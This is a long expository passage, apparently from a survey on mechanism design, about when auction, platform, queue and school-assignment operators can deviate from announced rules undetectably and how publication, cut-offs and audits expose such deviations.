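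The announced rule is a first-price auction with the reserve that fits the cost. When the reserve is 2, the only permitted bid is 2. When it is 1, bidders may offer 1 or 5/3, and those with a value of 2 offer 5/3. They win three times out of four and gain 1/3 when they win, so their average gain is 1/4. If they offered 1, they would gain 1 when they won but win only one time in four, so their average gain would also be 1/4.

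Suppose the seller's cost is 0. It calls Ella, tells her the reserve is 1, and gets a bid of 5/3. If it followed the rules, it would tell Dov the same and earn 5/3 whatever he bid. Instead it tells Dov the reserve is 2. If his value is 2, he pays that. If his value is 1, he declines, and the seller still has Ella's bid. By lying, the seller earns an average of 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 5/3, or about 1.83, compared with 1.67 for following the rules. Dov thinks the seller's cost is high, and if Ella loses, she thinks Dov also bid 5/3 and won the tie.

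This seller could avoid the problem by always setting the reserve at 2, which earns just as much on average. But if values and costs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each cost has a different best reserve. Banchio and colleagues prove that in the optimal first-price auction, the seller then has a profitable safe deviation with probability 1. If an earlier bid has beaten the reserve, the seller quotes the last bidder a higher one. If nobody has met the reserve, the seller quotes the last bidder a lower one, and because she doesn't know the others have dropped out, she bids as if she still had to beat them.

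The second trick also works in a Dutch auction, which was credible in the basic model. Suppose the seller's cost is 0.7 and two of the three bidders have passed at 2. An honest seller holds out for 2 from the third bidder and makes an average profit of 0.65. A dishonest seller claims a cost of 0 and lets the price fall towards 1. A third bidder with a value of 2 claims the object at about 1.86, for fear of losing it to two rivals who have in fact dropped out, and one with a value of 1 pays 1. The dishonest seller's average profit is about 0.73.

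More generally, no static auction can be both optimal and credible when the seller's cost is private, even if the auction does not have to be strategy-proof. Among sealed-bid auctions that treat all bidders alike and charge only the winner, the credible ones are first-price auctions with a public list of permitted bids that does not depend on the cost. The seller can use its cost only at the end, by keeping the object if the best bid is too low. This may be one reason secret reserves are common.

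The loss from accepting these limits can be small. Suppose that two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the seller's cost is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. A seller whom everyone trusted to follow any rule could make an average profit of about 0.266. A seller without that trust makes 0.246 with a public minimum bid of 0.625. Banchio and colleagues show that also permitting a bid of exactly 0.5, which the seller accepts only if its cost is 0, raises the profit to 0.263, about 1% below the trusted seller's profit.

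An ascending auction avoids even this loss. In the first-price auction, the seller profits from lying to Dov because it can get nothing more from Ella. In an ascending auction, it can still ask her for more. Suppose both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ella has agreed to 0.6 and is still in, and the seller has not yet called Dov. If the seller asks him to beat 0.6 and lets the two compete, it earns 0.653 on average. If it pretends to have a high cost and starts him at 0.8, it earns more when he accepts, but he accepts only one time in five, so its average falls to 0.647.

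The proof for the basic model carries over, because the seller's cost makes no difference to when a bidder should quit.

A seller who prefers sealed bids can restore credibility by announcing the reserve publicly before talking to anyone. A public deadline can also be enough. If all bids are due on Sunday at noon, as in some house sales, the seller has to quote each bidder a reserve before learning anything from the others. But some sellers want to keep the sale secret and can't use either method.

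### A secret deal with one bidder

A public announcement can't show what the seller did beforehand. In the same example, with a cost of 0, suppose the seller approaches Ella before announcing the reserve and offers her a choice. If she bids 1, the seller will announce a reserve of 1 and run the auction as usual. If she bids 1.48, the seller will announce a reserve of 2. If Dov then pays 2, he gets the object. Otherwise the seller will pretend the sale failed and quietly sell to Ella for 1.48.

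If Ella's value is 2, she takes the deal. She now wins half the time and gains 0.52 when she does, so her average gain is 0.26 instead of 0.25. The seller's average revenue rises from 1.67 to 1.74. Both gains come from Dov. When both bidders had a value of 2, he used to win half the time and gain 1/3, but now he has to pay his full value. Averaged over his two possible values, he loses about 0.083, of which the seller gets 0.073 and Ella 0.01.

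The deal also depends on Dov not knowing about it. If he knew, he would infer from a public reserve of 1 that Ella's value was only 1, and he would bid 1 instead of 5/3.

Banchio and colleagues call an auction strongly credible if it is credible and also rules out such deals. In the deals they consider, the seller approaches one bidder before hearing from anyone, and every other bidder must still have an innocent explanation for what he sees. The seller must gain on average, and the chosen bidder must do at least as well as before, whatever her value and even if she hopes for the most favourable reserve. The optimal ascending auction is strongly credible because a secret deal with Ella gives Dov no reason to change when he quits. The definition does not cover deals with two bidders at once or deals made during the sale.

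### Bidders who would pay more than they bid

The first-price auction also relies on bidders to refuse a second, higher offer once the bids are in. Sornwanee asks which auctions still work when neither side can make binding promises.

In this model, each bidder sends the operator a private message, such as a number or a survey answer. The operator then picks one bidder and offers a price, which that bidder accepts or rejects. An auction is very credible if it is a symmetric equilibrium of this game. This requires that the operator has no better offer to make given what the messages reveal, and that no bidder can gain by sending a different message given how the operator will respond.

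The usual first-price equilibrium fails this test whenever there is more than one bidder. With *n* bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of her value, so the operator can work out the winner's value and ask for all of it. The winner would then gain nothing, so nobody would bid this way. Any other equilibrium in which a higher value always leads to a higher bid fails for the same reason.

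With a single bidder, a first-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 is very credible, since she has no rival to outbid and the operator learns nothing from her message that would change the price. Sornwanee proves that in this case, with a countable set of messages, 1/2 is the only possible price. If two messages led to different prices, everyone would send the one with the lower price, and random prices cannot give bidders a reason to send different messages either. A shopping site can ask a customer how much she likes a product, but in equilibrium she will see the same price whatever she answers.

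An ascending auction with the right reserve looks safer here, because the operator never learns the winner's full value and loses on average by asking for more. But Sornwanee's model allows the operator only one offer. An operator that could try a high price and return later with a lower one would be harder to resist.

### Platforms between seller and buyers

Akbarpour and Li treat the seller and the auctioneer as one party. Online, a separate marketplace often runs the auction for a fee, so the operator can cheat the seller as well as the bidders. In a second-price auction, a platform can tell Ella that the next bid was 9, tell the seller that it was 5, and keep the difference. In *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions*, Chung, Wu and Shi (2025) cite the US government's 2023 antitrust suit over Google's ad exchange as evidence that such worries are real. They study auctions of several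 identical items in which anyone can register under any number of names.

Chung and colleagues also use a stricter test than Akbarpour and Li, whose definition ignores any deviation that carries even a tiny risk of detection. They let the platform take such risks, but count its gain as zero whenever an honest participant rejects the result. A platform that cheats with a one-in-a-million risk of getting caught therefore fails their test.

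The main design is an ascending auction with a fixed fee. In each round the platform raises the price, and each buyer privately says whether she is staying or quitting. Once the remaining buyers no longer outnumber the items, the platform posts the final price publicly. It then privately tells each buyer whether she won and tells the seller how many items sold. The buyers and the seller accept the result only if the posted price matches the round in which the platform told them to stop.

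| Who cheats | Example | Does the ascending auction remove the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer | registers under several names | yes |
| The platform | quotes one price to the buyer and a lower one to the seller | yes |
| The platform and one buyer | hand the buyer an item that a rival should have won | yes |
| The platform and two buyers | have one buyer quit early so that the other pays less | no, and no other strategy-proof auction does |
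| The seller | enters fake bids | on average |
| The platform and the seller | invent rivals who are still bidding | on average |

"On average" means that the buyers' values are independent draws from a regular distribution and that the cheats don't know them. The auction also needs the right reserve price.

The fee has to be fixed because a commission gives the platform a reason to collude with a buyer. Suppose the platform takes 10% of the price in a second-price auction, and Ella bids 10 and Dov 5. The platform asks Dov to bid 9. He loses either way, so this costs him nothing, but Ella's price rises from 5 to 9 and the commission from 0.50 to 0.90. The platform and Dov can share the extra 0.40.

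Chung and colleagues prove that every strategy-proof auction has this problem. A buyer who slightly exaggerates her value loses almost nothing, so if this noticeably raised the platform's fee, she and the platform would gain together. A large exaggeration is many small ones added up, so the fee can't depend on the bids, apart from rounding. Auction houses that charge a percentage of the price, as Christie's and Sotheby's do, therefore can't meet this standard.

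The public posting is also necessary, at least if the seller sends no messages during the auction or if participants cannot verify each other's identities. Suppose a thousand buyers with the same value want one item, so each has almost no chance of winning. Without a public record, the platform could pick one of them as its partner, enter her in a small auction that she might well win, and tell most of the others that they had lost in a crowded one. A public final price makes it much harder to run two auctions at once, because every private result has to match that price.

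No strategy-proof auction can resist collusion between the platform and two buyers, unless buyers never gain from taking part. Because the platform's fee is fixed, the group gains only what its two buyers gain, so the auction must also resist collusion between any two buyers. An older theorem by Goldberg and Hartline shows that in such an auction, one buyer's value cannot affect what another gains. But when items are scarce, a buyer facing many rivals with high values must gain less than a buyer who is alone.

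A one-round, sealed-bid auction that is strategy-proof and resists collusion between platform and seller never earns more than some posted-price auction. Akbarpour and Li had shown that such an auction must earn less than the optimal one, and this result limits how much it can earn. With two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best posted price is about 0.58 and earns 0.385 on average, compared with 0.417 for the optimal auction.

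The ascending auction takes as many rounds as there are price steps. Chung and colleagues also describe a cryptographic version that needs a small, constant number of rounds, but it has the same limits. Cryptography can force the platform to compute the result correctly from the bids it receives, but it can't stop the platform from registering as a buyer or paying one to lie.

### Several users of the same machine

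Customers of a shared computer or network want amounts of capacity, and one customer's use may or may not leave less for another. Lovén and colleagues describe the limits on capacity with a polymatroid, a set of caps on the total amount each possible group of customers can use. Adding a customer to a group never lowers the group's cap, and it raises the cap of a large group by no more than it would raise the cap of a smaller group within it.

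In one example, two customers share a server. Either could use 2 units alone, but together they can use only 3, so they compete for one unit. The first customer bids 10 per unit and the second bids 5. The announced rule serves the higher bidder first and charges each customer the value the other loses because of her presence. The first customer gets 2 units and pays 5, because one of her units would otherwise have gone to the second customer, who valued it at 5. The second customer gets the remaining unit and pays nothing.

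The operator can now pretend that the second customer bid 6 and charge the first customer 6. The first customer sees 2 units and a bill for 6, just as she would if the second had really bid 6. If the caps added up, so that the two could use 4 units together, neither would limit the other's allocation and the operator would have nothing to lie about.

The trilemma that Lovén and colleagues prove for such markets depends on this kind of overcharging, so it applies only where customers really compete. If everyone knows that the first customer's value is between 10 and 11 and the second's is between 1 and 2, the optimal rule charges the first 10 a unit and the second 1 a unit, whatever they bid. Each customer knows her bill in advance, so the operator can't inflate it.

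An operator can also lie about the server's capacity. Suppose the server can supply 4 units. Under the rule in the example, each customer should then get 2 and pay nothing. If the operator claims that there are only 3, it can apply the rule perfectly and collect 5. A separate firm that assembles the capacity and earns a share of what customers pay for it can also gain by understating what it has, as Lovén and colleagues show.

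Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to publish the bids or have customers commit to them in advance. The other is to remove the operator's motive to inflate prices by passing all payments to the owners of the capacity. The operator must also have no stake in those owners, since even a small one would restore that motive. This second remedy does not stop a supplier from hiding capacity. For that, they propose a separate rule that requires knowing the supplier's costs.

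### A queue of four jobs

Many queues involve no payments. Suppose a laboratory's computer runs one-hour jobs, one at a time, starting at 9:00, and the announced rule is first come, first served. Submissions open at 8:00. Farid submits his job at 8:01, Gita at 8:10, Hugo at 8:20 and Iris at 8:30. The operator moves Iris to the front and tells each person only their own start time.

| Customer | Submitted | Correct start | Actual start | Innocent explanation |
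|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 8:01 | 9:00 | 10:00 | one person submitted before 8:01 |
| Gita | 8:10 | 10:00 | 11:00 | two people submitted before 8:10 |
| Hugo | 8:20 | 11:00 | 12:00 | three people submitted before 8:20 |
| Iris | 8:30 | 12:00 | 9:00 | nobody submitted before 8:30 |

The four explanations contradict each other, but nobody sees more than one of them. The problem is not specific to Iris. Four jobs can run in 24 orders, and any of the 23 wrong ones would leave all four customers with an innocent explanation, since none of them knows when the others submitted. The announced rule prevents the operator from starting a job at 9:30 but rules out almost nothing else.

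Farid, Gita and Hugo could not expose the operator even if they shared what they knew, because their jobs ran in the right order and a fourth person might have been ahead of them in the queue. They would need help from Iris, who has no reason to give it.

An operator that cares only about revenue has no motive to reorder a free queue. But an operator does have a motive if Iris is a friend or offers it 20 for an early start, and it can safely move her up.

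Signed arrival stamps would be only a limited help. Each customer would get a receipt showing when she submitted, with a digital signature that others can check but only the signer can produce. Farid could prove that he submitted at 8:01, so the operator could not later claim that he submitted at 8:40. But his 10:00 start would still be consistent with the rules if somebody else had submitted at 8:00.

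A published schedule listing everyone's arrival and start times would not be enough on its own either. To hide a broken rule, the operator would have to list a false arrival time for Iris, such as 8:00, but only she could tell it was wrong.

The two work together if the schedule includes the stamps and somebody other than the operator signs them. Anyone who reads the schedule can then see from Iris's 8:30 stamp that she should not have started first. If the operator signed the stamps, it could backdate hers. Consecutive numbers would make that harder, because Farid would already hold number 1. But the operator could enter a dummy job at 8:00 and later give its place to Iris, much as an auctioneer uses a fake bid. To prevent this, each stamp has to identify the customer and the job. Customers also need to get their stamps directly from the outside signer, because an operator that relayed their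 requests could hold Farid's back until Iris had submitted hers.

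## Who can detect a wrong assignment in matching

Students who lose a place seldom discover that their district broke its own rules. The favours in Washington's school lottery became public in May 2017, when the *Washington Post* described a secret report about them. Sirguiado and Xie also mention an official in Huaihua, China, who got more than 200 ineligible children into public primary schools between 2017 and 2020. A hard drive exposed that scheme. An audit exposed violations in Chicago. Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, quote the school board's inspector general, who checked more than 18,200 elementary-grade admissions for 2016–17 and failed nearly 6,900. Some principals didn't know the rules, and others knowingly broke them. One had improperly admitted her four children, a niece and a nephew.

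Other wrong assignments were mistakes. In Gothenburg, new software miscalculated the distances to schools, and an internal audit reported several errors in June 2020. In Boston, a fault in the grading system affected more than 100 applicants to selective public schools in 2019 and 2020. The city wrongly rejected some of them and admitted others who were not eligible. According to *Transparent matching mechanisms* (Möller, 2026), a student's tutor found the error after noticing that the official admission score did not fit the student's grades. Boston made a similar mistake in 2023, despite an external audit.

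The tutor succeeded because one student's papers contained both the grades and the score. A family that loses a lottery place to a politician's child has no such papers. It knows only that its child did not get in, which also happens to many families in an honest lottery.

### What one student can detect

Möller generously assumes that everyone knows the rule and each student's priority at every school, and that the district publishes every student's assignment. Only the students' preference lists stay private. Möller calls a mechanism transparent if it has no safe deviation, meaning that whenever an assignment is wrong, at least one student can tell on her own. The operator's motives don't matter, so the definition covers mistakes as well as favours.

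Deferred acceptance is not transparent. The three schools from the earlier example still have one seat each and the same priority orders: Ana, Cara, Ben at Oak; Ben, Ana, Cara at Elm; and Ana, Ben, Cara at Ash. Ana and Ben keep their lists, but Cara now ranks Ash first. Each student then has a different first choice, and deferred acceptance gives all three their first choices. Suppose the district swaps Ana's and Ben's places and publishes the result.

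| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference list | Elm, Oak, Ash | Oak, Elm, Ash | Ash, Oak, Elm |
| Correct place | Elm | Oak | Ash |
| Published place | Oak | Elm | Ash |
| Innocent explanation | Ben ranked Elm first | Ana ranked Oak first | Ana ranked Oak first and Ben ranked Elm first |

Ana knows that Ben has priority over her at Elm, so she assumes that he wanted it. Ben likewise assumes that Ana wanted Oak, where she has priority over him. Each got a second choice that the other would gladly have taken, but neither can tell.

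Under top trading cycles, the correct places and the explanations for the swap are the same. Ana has the highest priority at Oak and Ben at Elm, so the rule should have let them trade. The district blocks the trade and leaves each to assume that the other didn't want to trade.

Möller proves that hardly any good rule avoids this problem. A strategy-proof mechanism that is stable or efficient is transparent only if it is a dictatorship, in which students choose one after another from what is left. Efficient means that no other matching would make one student better off without making another worse off. Deferred acceptance is transparent only if all schools rank the students in the same order, which makes it a serial dictatorship. An efficient mechanism is transparent only if it is a sequential dictatorship, a slightly broader type in which the places earlier students took may determine who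 chooses next.

Dictatorships are transparent when the order is public, because every student can work out what was left when her turn came. If the order is Cara, Ben, Ana, Cara knows she should get her first choice. Ben can see what Cara took and knows he should get his favourite of the rest. The first student in the order whose assignment is wrong will therefore always notice.

### What deferred acceptance still guarantees

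Möller shows that an operator that announces deferred acceptance can deviate from it without being detected if and only if the deviation always produces a stable matching. Announcing the rule therefore binds the operator to produce stable matchings.

Suppose the published matching is unstable because Cara prefers Oak to her assigned school, and the seat there went to Ben, who has lower priority. Deferred acceptance never produces this outcome, whatever the other students reported. Cara knows her own preferences, the priority order and Ben's assignment, so she can prove that the system did not follow deferred acceptance. If the matching is stable, any student can suppose that everyone else ranked their assigned school first. Deferred acceptance would produce the published matching from those lists and her own, so she cannot rule out that the system followed its rules.

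Efficiency has no equivalent protection. Detecting a missed trade between Ana and Ben requires comparing their two lists, and neither student has both. Möller proves that if a mechanism is efficient and resists manipulation by groups, the operator can always hide some inefficient results unless the mechanism is a sequential dictatorship. This gives some support to the Boston officials who chose deferred acceptance over top trading cycles in 2005 and objected that the "behind the scenes mechanized trading" in top trading cycles made the assignment less transparent.

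Deferred acceptance also gives every student the best place she could get in any stable matching. If an operator secretly picks a different stable matching, some students lose and none gain. The operator can't help a friend's child this way, but it could harm students to please the schools, for example by secretly running the version of deferred acceptance in which schools make the offers. That version also produces a stable matching, but students can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under it. In 1995, the American programme that matches doctors to hospitals was accused of promising applicants a mechanism they could not manipulate and then using another. Researchers later confirmed the accusation.

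The hidden swap between Ana and Ben has a similar flaw. If the district makes the swap only when it receives exactly these three lists, Ana could have secured Elm by listing no other school. Deferred acceptance would be transparent if the district could guarantee that the mechanism it actually ran was strategy-proof for students, because deferred acceptance is the only stable mechanism with that property. The same guarantee would not always make top trading cycles transparent, because with four or more students, some priority orders still allow a hidden swap. But students have no obvious way to check such a guarantee.

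### When students see only part of the result

Most school systems don't publish the whole list, so Sirguiado and Xie let the amount of disclosure vary. They also assume that an operator deviates to favour somebody, so they ignore deviations that help no one. In their version, a matching is a safe deviation if

1. it differs from the correct result,
2. each student can explain what she sees by some set of reports from the others, and
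3. at least one student prefers it to the correct result.

A mechanism is credible if it has no such deviation for any combination of students' lists, so a single combination is enough to make it fail. In the auction definition, by contrast, the operator wanted revenue and compared its average revenue from deviating with its average revenue from following the rules.

Few mechanisms pass, so Sirguiado and Xie also rank those that fail. By their definition, deferred acceptance is more credible than the Boston rule if the Boston rule has a safe deviation whenever deferred acceptance has one, and strictly more credible if the Boston rule sometimes has one when deferred acceptance does not. Both conditions hold, however much students see. The Boston rule considers priorities only when too many students apply to a school in the same round, so students can find an innocent explanation for many more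 results.

The ranking also includes efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which Kesten proposed in 2010 to recover the trades that stability prevents. In the original example, in which Cara ranked Oak first, her claim to Oak kept Ana and Ben from getting their first choices, although she ended up at Ash. The adjusted rule removes such futile claims and runs deferred acceptance again. Without Cara's application to Oak, Ana gets Elm, Ben gets Oak and Cara still gets Ash. The rule is efficient, and no student does worse than under ordinary deferred acceptance, but it isn't strategy-proof.

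If students see the whole list, deferred acceptance is the only stable mechanism that is credible in this sense. The hidden deviations that Möller found are still possible, but they help nobody. Top trading cycles and the efficiency-adjusted rule are not credible even with full disclosure. Suppose that only Oak and Elm have seats. Ana has the highest priority at Oak, and Elm's order is Ben, Cara, Ana. Ana prefers Elm to Oak, Ben will accept only Oak, and Cara will accept only Elm. Under top trading cycles, Ana and Ben should trade priorities, so that Ana gets Elm, Ben gets Oak, and Cara gets nothing. An official who wants to help Cara can instead give her Elm, give Ana Oak, and leave Ben without a place. Ben assumes that Ana wanted Oak. Ana assumes that Ben wanted neither school, so his priority at Elm passed to Cara.

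If students see only their own places, the ranking reverses, and top trading cycles and the efficiency-adjusted rule become strictly more credible than deferred acceptance. In the original example, deferred acceptance should put Ana at Oak, Ben at Elm and Cara at Ash. An operator that wants to please Ana and Ben can swap their places, which gives both their first choice and leaves Cara's letter unchanged. With the full list, Cara would have seen Ben at Oak, where she has priority over him.

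Top trading cycles should give Ana and Ben their first choices in this example, so the operator can't help them further. Ana has the highest priority at Oak, so she knows she can never get anything worse than Oak, and Ben knows the same about Elm. The operator can't help Cara either, because moving her out of Ash would break one of these guarantees. The efficiency-adjusted rule is safe here for the same reason. In general, an efficient rule leaves no unused gains that an operator could hand out as favours.

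Showing the full list to nearly everyone is not enough to make deferred acceptance credible. Sirguiado and Xie show that a stable mechanism can have a safe deviation even if only one student doesn't see the full list. In this example, hiding the list from Cara alone would make the deviation safe, because nobody else has grounds to object.

They conclude that deferred acceptance suits districts that are willing to publish the full list, and that the two efficient rules may be better for other districts. Their ranking is a weak basis for choosing a rule, because it shows where undetectable favours are possible but not how often an official would want to grant one or how much harm it would do. It also covers only the two extremes. When students see part of the list, neither deferred acceptance nor the efficient rules necessarily rank higher. The results still hold when the number of schools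 a student may list is limited, as long as she can list at least two. More than 80% of centralised systems in primary and secondary education have such limits.

### Hidden lottery numbers

Disclosing every student's place is not enough to detect a wrong assignment if priorities depend on a secret lottery. Many districts sort students into broad priority groups and break ties at random. A student may then know her own position in the lottery but not anyone else's.

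Suppose no student has a special claim to any school, and a separate lottery at each school produced the three priority orders in the example. Cara knows she came second at Oak. When the published list shows Ben at Oak, she can suppose he came first, although he came third. Deferred acceptance is therefore no longer credible, even when everyone sees every assignment. Sirguiado and Xie find that when separate lotteries decide all the priorities, top trading cycles and the efficiency-adjusted rule are strictly more credible than deferred acceptance, whatever students see. If all schools use the same lottery, all three rules reduce to serial dictatorship and are equally credible.

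A district that relies on deferred acceptance for its credibility should therefore publish enough of the lottery results for students to check their places. Districts usually don't give students their lottery results before they rank schools. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (2025) recommends doing so. It predicts that students who can list only a few schools will choose better if they know their chances, and laboratory experiments support this. Early disclosure would also make cheating harder, because once Cara knows her number, the district can't change it to suit the lists it has received.

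### How many students have to compare notes

Students may also talk to each other. Grigoryan and Möller, in *Auditability in School Choice*, measure how many of them would have to pool their information. A group knows its members' preference lists, priority scores and places. It detects a deviation if no combination of lists and scores from the other students could have led the rule to give the group's members those places. For a rule *φ*, the auditability index is

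#*φ* = max over *θ* and *μ* ≠ *φ*(*θ*) of min { |*G*| : group *G* detects *μ* },

where *θ* stands for everyone's lists and scores, *φ*(*θ*) is the correct assignment and *μ* is a wrong one. For each wrong assignment, the formula takes the smallest group that can expose it. The index is the size of that group for the assignment that is hardest to expose.

The Boston rule, or immediate acceptance, has an index of 2. With the original lists, it should give Elm to Ana, Oak to Cara and Ash to Ben. Suppose an official who wants to help Ben gives him Elm instead, with Ana going to Oak and Cara to Ash. Ana can't object on her own, because Ben has priority over her at Elm and may have ranked it first. But if she and Ben compare lists, they find that she ranked Elm first and he ranked it second. The Boston rule fills seats with first choices before it considers any second choice, so Ben's place at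 Elm is wrong whatever Cara reported.

The argument works for any wrong assignment under this rule. In the first round where a student should have got a seat but didn't, someone else has that seat. That person either ranked the school lower than she did, or ranked it equally high but had lower priority. The two students' lists and scores prove that the assignment is wrong. Serial dictatorship also has an index of 2, and the pair is a student who should have had a seat and the student later in the order who has it.

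Deferred acceptance is at the other end of the scale, with an index equal to the number of students. The first swap in this section, with Cara ranking Ash first, shows why. Each pair of students still has an innocent explanation for the places of Ana and Ben:

| Students who compare notes | What they can still suppose |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Cara ranked Oak first |
| Ana and Cara | Ben ranked Elm first |
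| Ben and Cara | Ana ranked Oak first |

Ana and Ben know that each wanted the other's place, but together they still can't prove that the assignment is wrong, because it would have been correct if Cara had applied to Oak. She would have displaced Ben, who would have gone to Elm and displaced Ana, who would have gone to Oak and displaced Cara, who would then have ended up at Ash. Only Cara knows that she never applied to Oak, so all three must share what they know to detect the swap. Grigoryan and Möller construct a similar case for any number of students. In a city with 50,000 applicants, 49,999 of them could share everything they knew and still be unable to prove that two students had the wrong places.

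Top trading cycles does better in this example. If Ana and Ben compare their preferences and priorities, they find that each had the highest priority at the school the other wanted. The rule would have let them trade at once, whatever Cara reported. In other cases, exposing a deviation from top trading cycles often requires everyone's information.

Deferred acceptance and the Boston rule belong to a larger family of rules that differ in when acceptances become final. Grigoryan and Möller find that only the Boston rule in this family has an index of 2, while every other rule may need all participants to detect a wrong assignment. Rules with an index of 1 are even easier to audit, but they violate very basic standards of efficiency. In single-item auctions, the first-price format is among the easiest to audit and the second-price format among the hardest, which is consistent with how the two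 compare on credibility.

The index measures information but doesn't account for whether people are willing to share it. Under the Boston rule, Ana needs help from Ben, who got his place through the favour and would lose it if he spoke up. The same problem arose with Iris in the queue for the laboratory's computer. The proof that two people are enough always pairs the student who lost the seat with the student who has it. An index of 2 is therefore more useful to an auditor who can demand any two files than to families who have to find each other.

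### Why deferred acceptance ranks both first and last

Deferred acceptance is the most credible of these rules when students see the full list, but it has the worst possible auditability index. The two results concern different kinds of cheating.

| Rule | Full list public: can a wrong assignment escape every student acting alone? | Can such an assignment help somebody? | Students who may have to pool information |
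|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship, public order | no | no | 2 |
| Immediate acceptance (Boston) | yes | yes | 2 |
| Deferred acceptance | yes | no | all |
| Top trading cycles | yes | yes | often all |

Favouring a student under deferred acceptance requires an unstable matching, because no stable matching gives any student a better place than the correct one does. If the district publishes the list and the priorities, the student who lost her seat can prove the instability alone. If it publishes neither, she needs information only from the student who has the seat. Detecting a deviation requires everyone's information only when the correct matching has been replaced with another stable one, which helps no student. Grigoryan and Möller count such replacements as deviations, but Sirguiado and Xie do not.

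Under the Boston rule, the correct assignment depends on how high each student ranked each school, and a published list of places doesn't include those rankings. Ana can see that Ben is at Elm, but not that it was his second choice. She needs his preference list, which is enough to show whether his place was assigned correctly.

A city that worries about favouritism should therefore give more weight to the result on credibility. The auditability index matters more to a city that worries about software errors, since a faulty program can produce a matching that benefits nobody. The index also matters if the operator has reasons to favour the schools over the students.

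### Checking a place against cut-off scores

Many systems publish cut-offs instead of names. A school's cut-off is the lowest score among the students it admitted, or zero if it has seats left. In a stable matching, each student gets the first school on her list whose cut-off she meets, so she can quickly check her own assignment.

Suppose scores produce the priority orders in the original example, in which Cara ranks Oak first. Deferred acceptance gives Oak to Ana, Elm to Ben and Ash to Cara.

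| | Oak | Elm | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's score | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Ben's score | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Cara's score | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Cut-off | 90 | 90 | 70 |

Ben's first choice is Oak, where his 70 is below the cut-off. His second is Elm, where he has exactly the required 90, so Elm is correct. Cara misses the cut-offs at Oak and Elm and meets the one at Ash. None of them needs to know who the others are or what they wanted.

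Suppose the district swaps Ana and Ben as a favour to both. The true cut-off at Oak is then 70, and Cara, with 80, would know that the seat should have been hers. If the district posted a false cut-off of 85, Cara's check would pass, but Ben would see that he got into Oak with a score below the posted minimum. Möller uses this argument to show that cut-offs still hold an operator to stability even when students see only their own places, because either the wronged student or the admitted one must notice a discrepancy. But here only Ben can detect the false cut-off, and he has little reason to report it because he got his first choice.

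The argument also applies only to seats that somebody has taken. If Oak has two seats, the district can fill one, hold the other to give away later as a favour, and post a cut-off of 90. In a large city, every student with a lower score will assume that someone with at least 90 has the second seat.

Cut-offs also don't reveal a switch to another stable matching. In the version where Cara ranks Ash first, the district can make its hidden swap and post cut-offs of 90, 90 and 70, and every student will find her place correct. The right cut-offs would have been 70 at Oak and 80 at Elm, but only someone with all the lists could know that.

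### Reserved seats

Cut-offs are harder to use when a school reserves some seats for a particular group, because a student may then face two cut-offs. According to a news report, a family in Shenzhen, China, found in 2025 that a reserved high-school seat they thought should be their daughter's had gone to an ineligible student at her middle school. Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Verifiable affirmative action in centralized school admissions*, use the case to introduce the requirement that each student be able to check both her school and her type of seat from her own score and the published cut-offs.

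Chinese cities typically reserve at least half the places at sought-after high schools and divide them among middle schools in proportion to enrolment. Suppose a high school has one open seat and one seat reserved for middle school A. Lin (660 points) and Mei (610) attend school A, and Wu (650) attends another school. If the high school fills the reserved seat first, Lin takes it and Wu gets the open seat. If it fills the open seat first, Lin takes that one and Mei gets the reserved seat. Lin is admitted either way, but which seat she gets determines whether Mei or Wu is admitted.

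A student who meets both cut-offs can't tell from her score alone whether her seat is open or reserved. Hu and Zhang therefore consider two simple conventions. Under a reserve-first convention, anyone who meets the cut-off for her group's reserved seats has a reserved seat. Under an open-first convention, anyone who meets the open cut-off has an open seat. In the example, filling the open seat first gives an open cut-off of 660 and a reserved cut-off of 610. Lin can then confirm that she has the open seat, and Mei can confirm that she has the reserved one.

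Hu and Zhang prove that among mechanisms that assign both types of seat together, essentially only two are strategy-proof, never give a student a place she would refuse, and allow this check. Both are forms of deferred acceptance, one for each convention. With more than two groups of students, filling the seats in a fixed order doesn't work. For the open-first version, each school has to run its own small deferred-acceptance procedure that treats applicants as preferring open seats to reserved ones. Hu and Zhang recommend this version because it gives a reserved seat only to a student who could not have won an open one.

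Many Chinese cities make the check easy by assigning the two types of seat in separate stages, so a student knows her type of seat from the stage she got in at. But she may have to choose between a safe place in the first stage and a better one in the second, which rewards guesswork. Whichever mechanism a city uses, Hu and Zhang assume the published cut-offs are true. Mei can use their check to find out whether her place fits the cut-offs, but not whether another student was eligible for his seat.

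Publishing the names of the students in one group doesn't necessarily solve this either. Sirguiado and Xie compare two policies. One gives minority students priority for a number of reserved seats, which others may use if they stay empty. The other limits how many majority students a school may admit. If the full list of assignments is public, deferred acceptance is credible under both policies. If students see only their own places and those of minority students, deferred acceptance is more credible with reserved seats than with the majority limit, as long as the two numbers add up to each school's total seats. Before 2024, some Chinese universities admitted artistically talented students under a policy similar to the majority limit. They had to publish the qualified candidates and the requirements, but suspicions of favouritism persisted, and China ended the policy.

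### How much information a full check needs

Cut-offs are attractive partly because they are short. Under deferred acceptance, a city with 500 schools and 100,000 applicants can publish 500 numbers, and every student can work out her place from them. Top trading cycles also has cut-offs, but a student's place may depend on where else she has priority, so the city may need a number for every pair of schools. With 500 schools, that is about 250,000 numbers, which is longer than a list of all 100,000 students' places.

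In *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms*, Gonczarowski and Thomas study how long a public message must be if students must also be able to verify the matching. Whenever the message describes a wrong matching, at least one student must be able to tell by comparing it with what she knows. They prove that for both deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, the length of such a message must grow at least in proportion to the number of applicants, and they construct messages that come close to this minimum, with a few bits for each applicant. Deferred acceptance therefore loses its advantage, because although the 500 cut-offs are enough for students to find their places, no message of that length can prove that the places are right.

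A district that wants its matching checked has to publish something about the students as well as the schools. A few bits for each of 100,000 students would fit in a file smaller than a typical photograph, so storage is not the obstacle.

The result also depends on students knowing the priorities beforehand. If the message has to include them, the minimum length for verifying deferred acceptance with *n* applicants and *n* places grows with *n*² instead of *n*. For 10,000 applicants, that is on the order of 100 million bits instead of tens of thousands. A district can avoid most of this increase by fixing and publishing its priority rules before anyone applies.

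### Applying to one school at a time

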